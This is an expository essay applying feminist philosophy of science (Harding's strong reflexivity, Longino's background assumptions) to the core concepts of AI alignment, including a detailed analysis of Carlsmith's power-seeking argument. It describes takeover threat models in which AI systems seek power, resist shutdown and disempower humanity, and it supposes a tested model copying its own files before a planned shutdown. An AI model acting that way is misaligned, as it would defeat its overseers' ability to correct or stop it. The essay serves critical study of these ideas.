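# Examining the background assumptions of AI alignment's core concepts: the rational agent, general intelligence and human values

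## What strong reflexivity is, and the three concepts it is applied to

Strong reflexivity is a standard for research from feminist philosophy of science. It requires researchers to examine their own community, and the concepts it takes for granted, as critically as they examine what they study. The philosopher Sandra Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, presents it as one part of a larger standard, strong objectivity. She was thinking mainly of biology and the social sciences, where feminist researchers had found bias in work that met the usual tests of rigour.

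AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The field is young and took several of its central concepts from older disciplines: the rational agent who maximizes utility, general intelligence, and human values. Alignment researchers use these concepts to describe what could go wrong with advanced AI and to decide what to work on. If one of the concepts carries an assumption that nearly everyone in the field shares, peer review within the field is unlikely to catch it, which is the situation Harding designed her standard for.

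### Harding's argument

By the early 1990s, feminist researchers had published many findings of sexist and androcentric (male-centred) bias in respected science. Harding judged their results less distorted than those of colleagues who professed neutrality. She starts by asking how this could be, since the feminist researchers had political aims, which are usually thought to spoil research. One explanation, which she calls spontaneous feminist empiricism, is that the earlier scientists were careless, and that following the existing methods properly would have removed the bias. Harding accepts this as part of the answer but also blames the methods themselves.

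She first argues that beliefs common to a whole culture function as evidence at every stage of an inquiry. They affect which problems scientists select, which hypotheses they form, how they design a study, how they collect and sort the data, when they stop, and what they report. She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. The care of bodies and houses falls mostly to women, and the better they do it, the more it looks to men like part of nature rather than labour. A theorist who sees it that way will leave it out of a theory of work. Nobody will then form hypotheses about it or gather data on it, so no result will contradict his theory.

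Replication is fairly good at removing the values on which scientists differ. When a second team repeats an experiment, the phenomenon stays the same while the observers change, so a bias peculiar to the first team shows up as a discrepancy. Where scientists all agree, every repetition gives the same result, and Harding finds no rule or technique in scientific method even for identifying the shared belief, let alone eliminating it. In *After Mr. Nowhere*, a later restatement, Harding (2015) uses "weak objectivity" for the outcome when everyone with the standing to repeat an observation shares the assumptions of those who first made it. If a profession admits only people who benefit from some social arrangement, having more of its members check a result adds little.

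Philosophers of science have traditionally separated the context of discovery, in which scientists choose problems and define their key terms, from the context of justification, in which they test hypotheses. They held that scientific method governs only the testing. Harding objects that this leaves values built into definitions undetected, because scientists take the definitions as given when they test hypotheses. This part of her argument bears most directly on terms such as "intelligence" or "rational".

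Harding concludes that researchers must place themselves "on the same critical, causal plane" as the objects they study. Strong reflexivity requires them to ask what caused their community's beliefs, both those they consider true and those they have given up. Harding also makes the more contentious claim that a maximally critical study of this kind has to start from the lives of people whom the community has marginalized. She argues that the daily activities of those at the top of a society limit what they can notice about it, while people in other positions run into problems that the accepted account leaves unexplained.

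A perspective developed in this way is called a *standpoint*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, most standpoint theorists think people achieve a standpoint through critical reflection on power and do not have one simply by birth. Harding remarks that Hegel was not a slave, yet he could analyse the relation of master and slave from the slave's side. On her account, marginalized lives supply questions and research agendas, but the answers may lie elsewhere, often in the conduct of policymakers. A good starting point does not guarantee a good result, and Harding later wrote that researchers still have to be fair to the evidence and to their severest critics. She concedes that nobody gets completely outside the prevailing ways of thinking, but she thinks a small degree of freedom from them is enough to begin.

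### Positionality statements and organized criticism

Social scientists sometimes attach a positionality statement to a paper, disclosing their gender, nationality, class or training and reflecting on how these may have influenced the work. Strong reflexivity does not require such a statement. "Personal fingerprints are not the problem," Harding writes, since ordinary method usually removes them. If ten authors from ten countries wrote an alignment paper and each included a frank statement, they might still all define a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility, because they learned the definition from similar textbooks, and none of the statements would mention it. Harding does want researchers to consider how their race, class and gender affect what they choose to study. But in her later paper she also asks them to consider the influence of working in particular institutions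 at a particular time, which would help them notice a concept they all share.

The philosopher Helen Longino takes a different approach to shared assumptions in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996). In her view, which she calls contextual empiricism, observation and experiment are the firmest grounds for judging a theory, but data and hypotheses differ in content. For instance, the data may consist of correlations while the hypothesis asserts a cause, so the hypothesis does not follow logically from the data. Scientists connect the two with a *background assumption*, a belief, often unstated, that makes a piece of evidence count for a hypothesis. With a different assumption, the same data can support a different hypothesis.

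The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sixteenth-century astronomers who looked for stellar parallax, the small shift in the stars' positions that a moving Earth should produce, and did not find it. Those who believed that the Earth stands still took this as confirmation, while those who believed that it moves inferred that the stars are very far away.

What keeps background assumptions from being a matter of taste, for Longino, is criticism among scientists who hold different points of view. The criticism has to reach, as Longino says elsewhere, the assumptions in observation and in reasoning, in judgements of plausibility and in the application of methods. She sets four conditions for it to work:

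- The community has public forums for criticism.
- It changes its beliefs in response, and does not merely put up with dissent.
- It has publicly recognized standards to which critics can appeal.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that consensus does not come from power or from the exclusion of dissenters.

Equality here requires including all relevant perspectives, but it does not give an untrained person the same say as an expert on every matter.

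Longino holds that in a community of this kind no set of assumptions dominates merely because it is common or invisible. She is therefore concerned with the same problem as Harding, but they differ on where the criticism should come from. Longino relies on the membership and rules of the community and gives no group a privileged starting point. She has also objected that standpoint theory offers no non-circular way to decide which standpoints deserve the privilege. The astronomers fit her account well, because they disagreed about the motion of the Earth and could see what divided them, whereas Harding worries about assumptions that nobody disputes. The two accounts are more useful together for studying inherited concepts, because a critic can use Longino's to state exactly what an assumption contributes to an argument, and Harding's gives a reason to expect that even diligent insiders will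 overlook some assumptions.

### Man the hunter, woman the gatherer

A case from the study of human evolution fits the pattern that worried Harding. Scientific American's *The Theory That Men Evolved to Hunt and Women Evolved to Gather Is Wrong* summarizes the "man the hunter" theory as claiming that hunting was a major driver of human evolution and that only men hunted, while women looked after children and the home. Feminist anthropologists answered with "woman the gatherer", which claimed that women's gathering of plant food drove many of the same developments, including tool use.

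An archaeologist who assumes that early tools mattered mainly for hunting will see a chipped stone as a weapon or a butchering knife. Another, who assumes that early humans lived mainly on what they gathered, will see the same stone as a tool for digging up or preparing roots, and the stone fits both readings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars who described the evolution from ape to human as a heroic drama concentrated on presumably male activities and so lost sight of alternatives "equally supported by the data". One alternative gives the leading role to gathering combined with child care, and another gives it to language, which both sexes used.

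A rival hypothesis exposed the assumption. Better dating or more careful excavation would not have done so, because the assumption concerned what the stones were evidence of. The belief was never quite universal; anthropologists had rejected the cruder popular versions as early as the 1950s.

Exposing an assumption does not refute it, however, and this case is still partly open. In 2023 Abigail Anderson and colleagues argued that both sexes hunt in many foraging societies, and that the idea that only men hunt is largely a myth. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *Is "Man the Hunter" a Myth?*, sides with a reply that defends a real sex difference in hunting. The two sides are now arguing over evidence about who hunts, as they should once someone has stated the assumption openly. Even if men did most of the hunting, that would not prove the larger claim that hunting drove human evolution.

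### An early application to AI

Alison Adam brought this kind of scrutiny to artificial intelligence in her 1998 book *Artificial Knowing*. In *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, Keyes and Creel (2022) retell her critique and ask how much of it still holds. Adam's main example was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat founded in 1984. Many AI programs of the time were expert systems, which combined a store of facts about one subject, such as medicine, with rules for drawing inferences from them. They failed unpredictably at the edges of their subject. A program that recommended doses of painkiller might have no information about how injuries from a fall off a roof differ from those from a car crash. Lenat's remedy was to have engineers enter common sense by hand, as an enormous knowledge base of facts that everybody supposedly knows.

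According to one entry, a driver in mid- or late-twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles per hour over the limit. The engineers tagged this as knowledge rather than belief because they considered it uncontroversial. Adam replied that it was uncontroversial to them, a group of mostly white, middle-class, male professionals. The chance of a ticket may also depend on the driver's race, age or sex, or on the type of car. Showing that the police treat drivers differently on these grounds would take data on ticketing, but her objection to the tag requires only that people in other positions could reasonably dispute the entry. Further checking by the same team would not have helped, since each engineer would presumably have agreed with the entry.

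Cyc's builders acknowledged that its knowledge base represented "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". Much like a positionality statement, this disclosed the builders' position but did not change any of the entries.

Adam made a related point about Soar, a problem-solving system that Allen Newell based on studies of how people solve problems. The subjects were young male students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and the developers treated this as irrelevant to whether the theory held for people in general. Their method was empirical, but an assumption about whose thinking can represent everyone's had already determined whom they tested.

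Adam also tried to build something better, which critics of AI do less often. She proposed a legal program for injured people. Legal programs of the period usually predicted whether a case would succeed, but Adam's would show the user past cases similar to her own and leave the decision to her. Adam designed it this way because the misogyny of the legal system undermines the confidence and self-trust of women who encounter it, and her program treats the user as someone whose knowledge and judgement count.

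Most current AI uses machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from existing data instead of depending on facts that engineers type in. Keyes and Creel think Adam's complaint has become more pressing with this technology, because developers draw on large free sources such as Flickr, Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl, and their systems reproduce the gaps in those sources. Yet they doubt that adding the missing people to the data is enough. When critics complained of bias in facial recognition, they questioned the data but not the purpose of the system, and companies used the complaint to justify bringing more diverse populations into their surveillance. Keyes and Creel favour federated learning as a partial solution. In this approach, many parties train a model together while each keeps its own data, so no single organization has to collect everything.

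Cyc was convenient to study this way because a critic could look up the disputed belief in its database. In alignment research, the corresponding beliefs are part of the definitions, and a reader has to know those definitions before looking for the beliefs.

### The concepts that alignment researchers use

**Alignment** researchers try to ensure that an AI system acts on the goals that its designers, its users or people at large want it to have. Part of the difficulty is technical. A developer trains a system on a signal that a computer can measure, and the system may come to pursue that signal instead of what the developer meant by it. For example, a program that recommends videos and is rewarded for clicks may learn to promote whatever makes people angry. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but alignment researchers worry most about systems capable enough to act effectively on a wrong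 goal and to resist correction. They set out these worries as *threat models*, which describe who or what would cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions.

**The utility-maximizing agent.** An expected utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, its expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

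where P is the probability of the outcome given the action, U is the value of the outcome on the agent's scale, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose that a safe action yields 10 units for certain, and a gamble yields 30 units or nothing with equal probability. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so the agent gambles. The definition leaves open what U measures, which could be human welfare or the number of paperclips in the world. It does not require the agent to calculate anything either, as long as its choices fit the pattern. Some alignment researchers use the maximizer as a model of what very capable systems will come to resemble, partly because of coherence arguments, according to which an opponent could lead any other kind of agent into sure losses.

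In alignment research, **general intelligence** usually means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program lacks it, however well it plays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means a system that matches people at most cognitive work, and a superintelligence is one that far exceeds them, though definitions vary enough that two researchers can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. The concept of general intelligence combines breadth with the idea that intelligence is a quantity, so that an animal, a person and a future machine can be placed on a single scale. But a system could have broad abilities even if no such scale existed.

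**Human values.** An aligned system is supposed to respect or promote human values. Developers need them in a form a machine can learn from, and often settle on preferences. They show people two answers from a language model, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict the replies. They then use its score as a proxy for what people value. Theorists sometimes make the stronger assumption that a person's values amount to a utility function, which a machine could infer from behaviour. Such work rests on *preferentism*, the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that rationality consists in satisfying them as fully as possible. The word "human" doesn't specify which humans, and people disagree, so somebody also has to decide whose preferences go into the training data and how to combine them.

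**Orthogonality and instrumental convergence.** Two theses connect these concepts. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, nobody can count on a highly intelligent machine to work out what is good and do it. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some means, such as survival, resources and power, serve most final goals. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that sells shoes have different goals, but both would do better with more computing power, and neither can finish its work if it is switched off.

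A well-known argument for catastrophe combines these ideas. Developers build a system whose general intelligence exceeds their own, and it behaves as an expected utility maximizer. Given orthogonality, its utility function may differ from human values. Given instrumental convergence, it gathers resources and resists being switched off, and it succeeds because it is more intelligent than the people trying to stop it. Not every alignment researcher accepts the argument in this form, and much practical work in the field doesn't rely on it. But when researchers do rely on it, its concepts can serve as background assumptions in Longino's sense. Suppose a model under test tries to copy its own files to another computer before a planned shutdown. A researcher who assumes the model is something like a maximizer will count this as early evidence of instrumental convergence, while one who assumes it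 reproduces patterns from the many stories about rebellious machines in its training data will count the same behavior as evidence of imitation.

To apply strong reflexivity here, a researcher would find the step at which an argument needs the concept, trace how the concept took its present form, and test whether an inherited assumption in it is at fault. The researcher would then revise the concept and work out which threat models and research priorities change. To meet Harding's demand about starting points, the researcher would start with people who live with AI systems and have little say in how the field frames its problems, such as workers who label training data or applicants whose claims a program sorts. Few published works carry out this whole procedure for alignment. Most do only one step, either tracing where a concept came from without revising the threat models or repairing a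 formal definition without asking why the field adopted it.

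## Finding where an alignment argument depends on a concept

An argument can mention a concept without depending on it. For example, a writer may call a future system superintelligent when the argument requires only that it be very good at hacking. Objecting to the idea of superintelligence would then not weaken the argument. To check whether an argument depends on a concept, a reader can replace the concept with a weaker one and see whether each step still follows. If a step no longer follows, it depends on the original concept, and any assumptions the concept has inherited from economics or psychology matter there.

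To find where an alignment argument depends on a concept, some critics analyze a single argument in detail, some code many papers for their assumptions, and a few build systems themselves while questioning the vocabulary they use.

### Taking one argument apart

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, restated a common case for worrying about catastrophe as six premises. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and hoped that a complete argument would make disagreement more productive. Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, and all of them concern the years up to 2070:

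1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build them so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact (say, more than a trillion dollars of damage in total).
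5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization.

Carlsmith defines a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model would let it predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. The Go program AlphaGo engages in agentic planning but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

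The table below sets out what each premise needs and what it can do without.

| Premise | Concepts it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | Skill at tasks that bring power; planning; strategic awareness | A utility function; artificial general intelligence |
| 2. Incentives | The usefulness of planning and strategic awareness, or their emergence as by-products of training | The claim that every capable system becomes a planner |
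| 3. Difficulty of alignment | Objectives; designers' intentions; instrumental convergence | A system that shares its designers' values |
| 4. Harmful power-seeking | Planning thorough enough to find and use routes to power | One objective that stays constant in all circumstances |
| 5. Disempowerment | Power, and the ability of human institutions to correct failures | A single dominant system; a sudden jump in capability |
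| 6. Catastrophe | A judgement about which futures are valuable | The view that humans should always keep power |

None of the six premises requires an expected utility maximizer. Carlsmith says he wants to avoid relying on utility maximization, and he models planning on ordinary human activity, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. A planner does not need to contain an explicit objective function or plan all the time. It only has to come close enough to planning that observers can predict its behaviour by asking what would further its objectives. A proof that real agents violate the axioms of expected utility theory would therefore not refute any of the premises.

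The argument does still depend on something related to the maximizer, which is how thoroughly a system searches for ways to reach its objectives. Premises 3 and 4 rely on the prediction that a system will by default seek power if it is pursuing a problematic objective, power would help it do so, and its model of the world lets it recognize this. Carlsmith considers an AI that runs an electrical grid and plans, against its designers' wishes, to send electricity only to town A. Such a system might never consider plans that involve taking power, perhaps because training had discouraged them. He grants that this is possible and treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. If every planner in the argument were like this one, premise 4 would no longer follow. A critic of the rational agent should therefore look for an inherited assumption in how thoroughly the argument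 expects systems to search.

Carlsmith says this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. People may use a looser definition of planning when they argue that developers will build planners than when they argue that planners will seek power. He also sketches a version of the argument that does not use the vocabulary of agency. Suppose that a system reliably brings about some outcome in many complex circumstances, and that power would help it do so in a new one. If its behaviour generalizes to the new circumstance, one should expect it to seek power there. The case for expecting this is weaker if its developers trained it to produce the outcome without any visible power-seeking.

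Carlsmith's argument depends less on general intelligence. He uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities, including planning, learning and communicating, and says that very little depends on the term. He accepts that these abilities vary along many dimensions but thinks comparisons are still possible, just as a mansion can be a better home than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. Premise 1 requires only that AI systems outperform humans at certain tasks, which many smaller systems could do by working together.

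A small change in a premise's wording can reintroduce the concept of general intelligence. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches Carlsmith's premises with the claims in her review, and she warns that the two are closely related but not identical. The table pairs Carlsmith's superiority at some tasks that bring power with Hadshar's systems that perform many important tasks at or above human level, which is nearer to general intelligence. It also pairs strategic awareness with situational awareness, which means that a system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system could know both of these things and have no idea what it would gain from extra computers. A critic who has worked out which concepts one version depends on can't assume that the other version depends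 on the same ones.

Human values enter Carlsmith's argument mainly at premise 6. Up to that point, he defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. By this definition, a cleaning robot can count as aligned without knowing anything about its owner's politics. So can a system that faithfully carries out a malicious designer's plan. Carlsmith acknowledges that designers' intentions might not be good, but sets that problem aside as part of the broader challenge of making AI go well. Premise 6 requires a value judgement, because someone who expected AI systems to create a good future by default would have less reason to regret losing control to them. Carlsmith doubts that intelligent systems will converge on good objectives, but he argues for this only briefly.

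Breaking an argument into steps in this way lets a critic tell a defender exactly which step is in dispute. It also helps the critic avoid attacking a popular summary instead of the full argument. The short argument in the previous section, in which a superintelligent maximizer resists being switched off, is easier to state and criticize than Carlsmith's. Someone who refuted it by showing that no real system maximizes expected utility might think they had also refuted the worry about power-seeking, even though they hadn't addressed Carlsmith's six premises.

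Examining a careful argument also has a drawback, because researchers may keep using the maximizer to select problems and interpret experiments even if a colleague has shown that the central worry doesn't depend on it. A defender can then cite Carlsmith whenever a critic objects, while the assumption continues to influence the field's daily work. Finding the shared assumptions that concerned Harding requires reading a large part of what the field writes.

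### Coding papers on existential risk

In *AI Going Rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for tacit assumptions in peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They asked how the papers define AI, connect it to risk, and treat time and probability. They also asked which material, institutional and economic conditions the papers discuss, since any future AI will need chips, money and data centres.

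In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. The search returned 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. The three researchers read the abstracts and kept 110 articles that dealt mainly with existential risk and AI's role in it. They dropped another 29 while reading the full texts, leaving 81. At least two researchers read each paper, using a common coding sheet.

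Bareis and colleagues found that many papers present AI as a competitor of humans and measure its progress by games and benchmarks. A considerable proportion define dangerous AI by mental states such as consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. The papers then tend to switch from AI to artificial general intelligence, which they define poorly. They very commonly estimate when AI will become dangerous and how probable this is, but almost none discuss the background conditions. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, which argues that physical limits and declining research productivity are obstacles to runaway growth in machine intelligence.

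They used these results to draw up a list of questions for readers of such papers. One is whether the author moves from AI to artificial general intelligence, and by what criteria AI is supposed to become general. Another is whether the author assumes that more computing power will inevitably produce superhuman abilities. These questions also help in analysing a single argument, because each one can help locate a place where a concept may change its meaning between steps.

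The findings are harder to use. Bareis and colleagues report them in phrases such as "many papers" and "almost no contribution", so a reader can't tell whether a considerable proportion of the 81 papers means 20 or 50. They also don't report how often the reviewers agreed. But they have published the list of papers, so another team could count how many fit each finding.

The sample is a more serious problem. The three researchers chose indexed journals because they expected these to require rigorous argument. Yet they also cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Much alignment work also appears as forum posts, preprints and reports from AI companies. The researchers acknowledge that the two databases do not cover all views, and they suspect that critics of the existential-risk literature mostly publish elsewhere. Some of the literature's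 more careful defenders also publish elsewhere. Carlsmith's argument, for example, first circulated as a report from a funder, which a search for journal articles would miss.

The omission affects the conclusions. None of Carlsmith's six premises requires consciousness, and he treats whether an AI could deserve moral concern as a separate question. He discusses background conditions at some length, including competition between developers, regulation after accidents, and the laboratories and workers that a system would need to develop new technology. He gives probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think make speculation seem precise, but he calls his own highly unstable and subjective. Their study is therefore good evidence about a body of journal articles. It doesn't establish that the case for existential risk depends on machines being conscious, though a policymaker who read only their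 summary might easily think it does.

### Coding papers on value alignment

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, studied technical work that tries to align AI with human values. They began with four highly cited papers on training AI systems from human feedback (people's comparisons of a model's answers). They then collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four and met a criterion based on the phrase "value alignment". They sorted the resulting 576 papers by number of citations and kept 94 after discarding those that used the phrase only in passing.

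Their rubric has thirteen questions, most of which offer two answers and a third option for unclear cases. One is whether a paper assumes a single kind of value or several that can't be reduced to one another. Another is whether its account of values is "thin", treating them as quantities for calculation, or "thick", describing them within the life of a society. After a first reading, the team noticed how few papers defined value at all, so they added a question about that. Two annotators read each paper, and the team discussed many of their disagreements.

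The main results appear below, with two measures of how consistently the annotators answered. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Question | Result for the 94 papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe value? | 79% do not | 75% | 0.22 |
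| Does it treat values as measurable? | 90% do | 89% | 0.54 |
| Does it use preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 86% | 0.47 |
| Does it use utility maximization? | 87% do | 84% | 0.37 |
| Does it say whose values it means? | 91% name no specific group | 80% | 0.30 |
| Is its account of values thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 53% | 0.24 |
| Does it treat values as static? | 53% do | 51% | 0.13 |

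When nearly all papers get the same answer, annotators can often agree by chance. Two annotators who each answered "measurable" for a random 90% of the papers would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa can also understate agreement in such cases, and Smart and colleagues report a second statistic that allows for this. It is 0.78 for measurability and 0.69 for utility maximization, but only 0.06 for the distinction between thin and thick. The results on measurement, preferences and utility are therefore fairly dependable, but those on thin and static values are not. The annotators agreed in only 54% of cases on whether a paper assumed one kind of value or several.

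Two of the percentages that Smart and colleagues report conflict with their other figures. They give the average agreement as about 85%, but the fifteen rates in their table average about 70%. They also report that 29 papers stated how many human raters took part, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If 29 papers made up the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. Neither discrepancy overturns the main findings, but both matter to anyone who quotes the percentages.

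The team's choice of papers and questions also influenced the results somewhat. They say they based the rubric on the "provocations" in the first part of their paper, where they argue that the field wrongly substitutes preferences for values. All four starting papers concern training from human feedback. Developers who use that method usually train the system to earn higher scores from a model of the raters' preferences, so papers on this method will count as maximizing utility almost by definition. Smart and colleagues concede that the 87% is unsurprising for this reason. Starting with papers on human rights or product safety law might have produced a very different figure.

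They then draw the stronger conclusion that anyone who aligns models by optimizing preferences is committed to a set of beliefs about human values, including that values are individual, static and all of one kind. An engineer could reply that a single score is a convenient way to train a model and implies nothing about human nature. Some of the papers in the study support this reply. Smart and colleagues quote one in which Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns GPT-3, an early large language model, with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with human values in any broader sense.

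Whether the engineer is right depends on what a paper claims. If it claims only that raters preferred the new model's answers, its result holds even if human values are nothing like a utility function. If it claims that the model is now aligned with human values, it relies on the assumption that preferences represent those values, and an objection to that assumption weakens its conclusion. The rubric does not separate these cases, so someone would have to go through the papers again and apply the test of replacing the concept, which takes much longer than choosing between two answers.

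The findings still matter for strong reflexivity, because when most papers in a sample leave "values" undefined and substitute preferences, another paper from the same literature is unlikely to expose the substitution. A later study could reduce the risk that its design determines the result by letting defenders of the method write some of the questions and having people from outside both camps annotate the papers. Longino's conditions for criticism also support these changes, since critics and defenders would then appeal to standards that both had accepted in advance.

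### Building from what a metaphor leaves out

Dissection and coding are ways to analyse what researchers have already written, but the computer scientist Philip Agre was concerned with what they find hard to write at all. He trained at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, when most researchers there thought of intelligent action as making and carrying out plans. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), he describes how difficult it was to think of an alternative. The field's terms had both a precise technical meaning and a loose everyday one, so a researcher could describe almost anything a person did as carrying out a plan.

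Agre's remedy, which he called a critical technical practice, was to keep building systems while studying the history and language of the field. One identifies the metaphor that organizes the field's work, looks for what it neglects, and tries to build a system around that. In Agre's case the metaphor was planning, and what it neglected was everyday routine, in which people improvise from moment to moment and rely on their surroundings for reminders of what to do next.

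He and David Chapman built Pengi, a program that played an arcade game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at hostile bees. Pengi picked out objects by their role in what it was doing, such as the block it was pushing, and responded to them as the situation changed. It did this without making plans or keeping a detailed map of the game. Colleagues who would have ignored a philosophical objection to planning could watch a program play without planning.

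This history bears on premise 1, where agentic planning is one of the three required properties. Carlsmith has a partial answer, because he requires only that observers can usefully predict a system's behavior by treating it as if it planned, whatever goes on inside it. But he shares some of Agre's caution. He notes that squirrels bury nuts for the winter, and that it is unclear whether AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft, planned in any full sense. He also thinks people have often been wrong to infer that an AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task.

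A working program can also mislead. Pengi showed that a machine could play one arcade game without planning. MuZero, a much later system, learned models of board games and Atari video games and used them to plan its moves. Each shows that a certain design is possible, but not which design developers will prefer for running a company. A new metaphor also has margins, where it leaves things out, and a builder who has just abandoned an old metaphor will find it hard to notice them. Treating action as improvisation, for example, makes it easy to overlook tasks in which people think months ahead.

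Alignment researchers could try Agre's method on an example from Carlsmith, who imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several narrower systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. None of these systems has the goal of making the company succeed, though Carlsmith points out that the combined system still plans. People could perform some of the steps, including oversight. The prevailing picture of a single agent with a goal treats those people as marginal, but a researcher following Agre would design the system around their work.

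Such a prototype would bear on premise 2. Carlsmith says he would be substantially comforted if strategically aware planners turned out not to be uniquely useful. But he also expects competition to push out human participants as AI systems become faster. A prototype that worked well in a laboratory would not show whether companies would keep paying for the people in it.

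## Judging whether a concept's history counts against it

A critic might show that an alignment argument depends on a concept, then trace that concept to a theory of gambling or to the testing of schoolchildren. A defender can reply that the concept's origin has no bearing on whether it is any good. Rejecting an idea because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed, in a vision of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, regardless of how he thought of it.

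The defender can admit that values affect which topics scientists choose and what governments do with the results, and still keep the objection. The defender insists on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls impartiality, the principle that only a theory's relation to the evidence can justify accepting it. Besides, every concept has a history, and a determined critic can find something unflattering in most of them. Feminist philosophy of science grew out of a political movement, so if a suspect origin were enough to discredit an idea, it would discredit Harding's ideas too.

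The defender is right that a belief's origin cannot refute it, but it can remove support that the belief only seemed to have. Suppose a reader gives a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, then learns that nearly every expert accepts it. If experts are four times as likely to agree on it when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. Then the reader discovers that the experts all took the hypothesis from the same textbook and would have accepted it either way. Their agreement is now equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the probability returns to 50%. A critic who wants to lower it further needs other evidence.

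### When the origin of an assumption matters

Harding worried most about assumptions like the one in the textbook example, which nobody tested because everybody shared it. Researchers can use such an assumption in hundreds of papers without running a test that could show it is false. A historian can help by finding out whether anyone tried to test it and what happened to those who doubted it.

A concept's history also matters when a rival concept fits the evidence equally well, because the rival may have lost for reasons that had little to do with evidence, such as cost or fashion. Disciplines begin from different pictures of people. Economists study self-interested choosers, social psychologists study people responding to the social meaning of situations, and behavioural geneticists study the influence of genes. Each picture can explain much of the same conduct, and a researcher who learned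 only one may never notice that the others explain it too.

Sometimes the people who hold a belief also produce the evidence for it. The philosophers Catharine MacKinnon and Sally Haslanger describe men who use their power to make women comply, observe that women are compliant, and conclude that women are passive by nature. The observation may be accurate, but the men's power explains it at least as well as women's nature does. Engineers are in a similar position if they train a system to raise a score, observe it doing so, and draw conclusions about what capable systems do in general.

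A definition can also contain a value judgement that readers mistake for a fact, as Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript not yet peer reviewed. He borrows the term "mixed claim" from Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher who studied the science of wellbeing. A mixed claim states a causal or statistical relation, but the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential or political judgement. "Long commutes reduce wellbeing" is a mixed claim because defining wellbeing requires a judgement about what makes a life go well.

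Dung counts claims about alignment as mixed. In 2022 Bai and colleagues reported that alignment training had improved the abilities of large language models. Crowdworkers had judged which answers were helpful and harmless. Dung imagines someone who thinks long, nuanced answers help people more than their ratings suggest, because such answers are rewarding but take effort to read. By that person's standard, the same training may produce less helpful systems, and general conclusions about how easily developers can align a model may be false.

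Defenders reasonably reply that the results are conditional. If helpfulness is what crowdworkers rate highly, then the training works, and anyone who rejects that definition can ignore the conclusion. Dung answers that researchers seldom write this way. None of the abstracts of the experimental studies he discusses labels an assumption as ethical or presents a conclusion as depending on one. But he chose those studies as illustrations, and he concedes that only a comprehensive review could show how common this omission is. Also, when a paper states plainly that crowdworkers did the judging, readers already know most of what its conclusion depends on.

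### Four questions and two cases

A critic can turn these points into four questions to put to any concept:

1. Does the conclusion need the assumption?
2. Is there support for the assumption that is independent of the tradition it came from?
3. Does a rival concept fit the same evidence?
4. Does the rival predict better?

The previous section's test, which replaces the concept with a weaker one, answers the first question. Independent support can come from another method or another discipline, provided it did not borrow the assumption from the first. If a rival concept fits the evidence but predicts no better, neither concept has been shown to be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes feminist philosophers who treat the rivals in such a case as partial views. Scientists have reason to pursue both research programmes as long as each avoids clear error and has successes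 that the other lacks.

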